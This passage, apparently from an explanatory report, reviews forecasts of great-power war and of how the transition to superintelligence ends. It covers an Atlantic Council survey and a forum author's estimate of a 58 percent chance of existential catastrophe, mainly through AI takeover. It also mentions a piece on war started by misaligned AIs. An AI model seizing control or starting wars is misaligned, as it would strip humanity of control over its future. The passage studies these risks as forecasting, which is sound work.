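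*Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent survey that asked about world war, whether or not AI was involved. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveyed 447 strategists and forecasters in November and December 2025. More than 40 percent expected a world war within ten years, meaning a conflict among great powers on several fronts, compared with 40 percent a year earlier. Of those who expected a war, 43 percent (about 17 percent of all respondents) thought it would probably start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea.

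The 40 percent is the share of respondents who expected a war, not the probability they gave it. If everyone who expected a war thought it at least 50 percent likely, and everyone else thought it less likely than that, the respondents' average probability could be anywhere from 20 to 70 percent. Even 20 percent is much higher than the historical rate of very large wars. Clauset's estimate of a 43 percent chance per century of a war as deadly as the Second World War works out to about 5 percent per decade, although a war between several great powers could kill fewer people than that.

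Other answers make the prediction harder to interpret. Only 22 percent of respondents expected a state or terrorist group to use nuclear weapons in the same period, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 18 percent expected a world war in which no one uses nuclear weapons. Although 58 percent expected AGI by 2036, that figure doesn't show whether they expected AGI to cause the war. The share who expected both AGI by then and a world war could be anywhere from almost zero to about 40 percent.

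The respondents may also be wrong. Most of them expected China to become the leading economic power by 2036, and two of the Atlantic Council's own economics experts, Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin, replied that this was very likely a mistake. They pointed out that forecasters had already moved the predicted date later as Chinese growth slowed.

### One estimate of how the transition ends

A forum author has tried to estimate the outcome of the whole transition to superintelligence. The author first estimates what the leading project will attempt, then how likely each attempt is to avoid an existential catastrophe:

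| What the leading project attempts | Chance of the attempt | Chance that the attempt avoids catastrophe | Chance of reaching this outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant country | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6, or 17% |
| Several independent powers | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4, or 25% |

The remaining 7/12, or 58 percent, is the chance of an existential catastrophe, in which humanity is destroyed or loses control of its future. A world counts as multipolar if no country gains a decisive strategic advantage before the end of the century. The author considers an attempt at dominance twice as likely as an attempt at a multipolar world, but only a third as likely to end well, because it would involve secrecy and haste.

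The arithmetic is right, but the author supports the four starting numbers with reasons rather than data. If an attempt at dominance and an attempt at a multipolar world were equally likely, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 50 percent. If an attempt at dominance were as safe as an attempt at a multipolar world, it would fall to 25 percent. A commenter questioned whether AI would give any country a decisive advantage before it became a danger to everyone. The author replied that this was possible if the leader had a large secret lead and a solution to alignment, but considered that combination unlikely.

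The 58 percent is mainly an estimate of the chance of AI takeover, not of war. The author expects a global nuclear war could set civilization back by decades or centuries, after which humanity would probably face the same choice again. Such a war could therefore kill billions and still be followed by any of the three outcomes.

None of these estimates is for a war between AI systems. Clarke and colleagues limited their war scenario to wars between humans, the Atlantic Council asked about great powers, and the forum post did not treat war as a final outcome. The AI Futures Project piece discussed a war started by misaligned AIs but gave no probability for it.

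A forecaster estimating that probability would first have to decide whether to count wars that AIs start through governments, such as the one the drone strike in the competing-AIs story could have caused.
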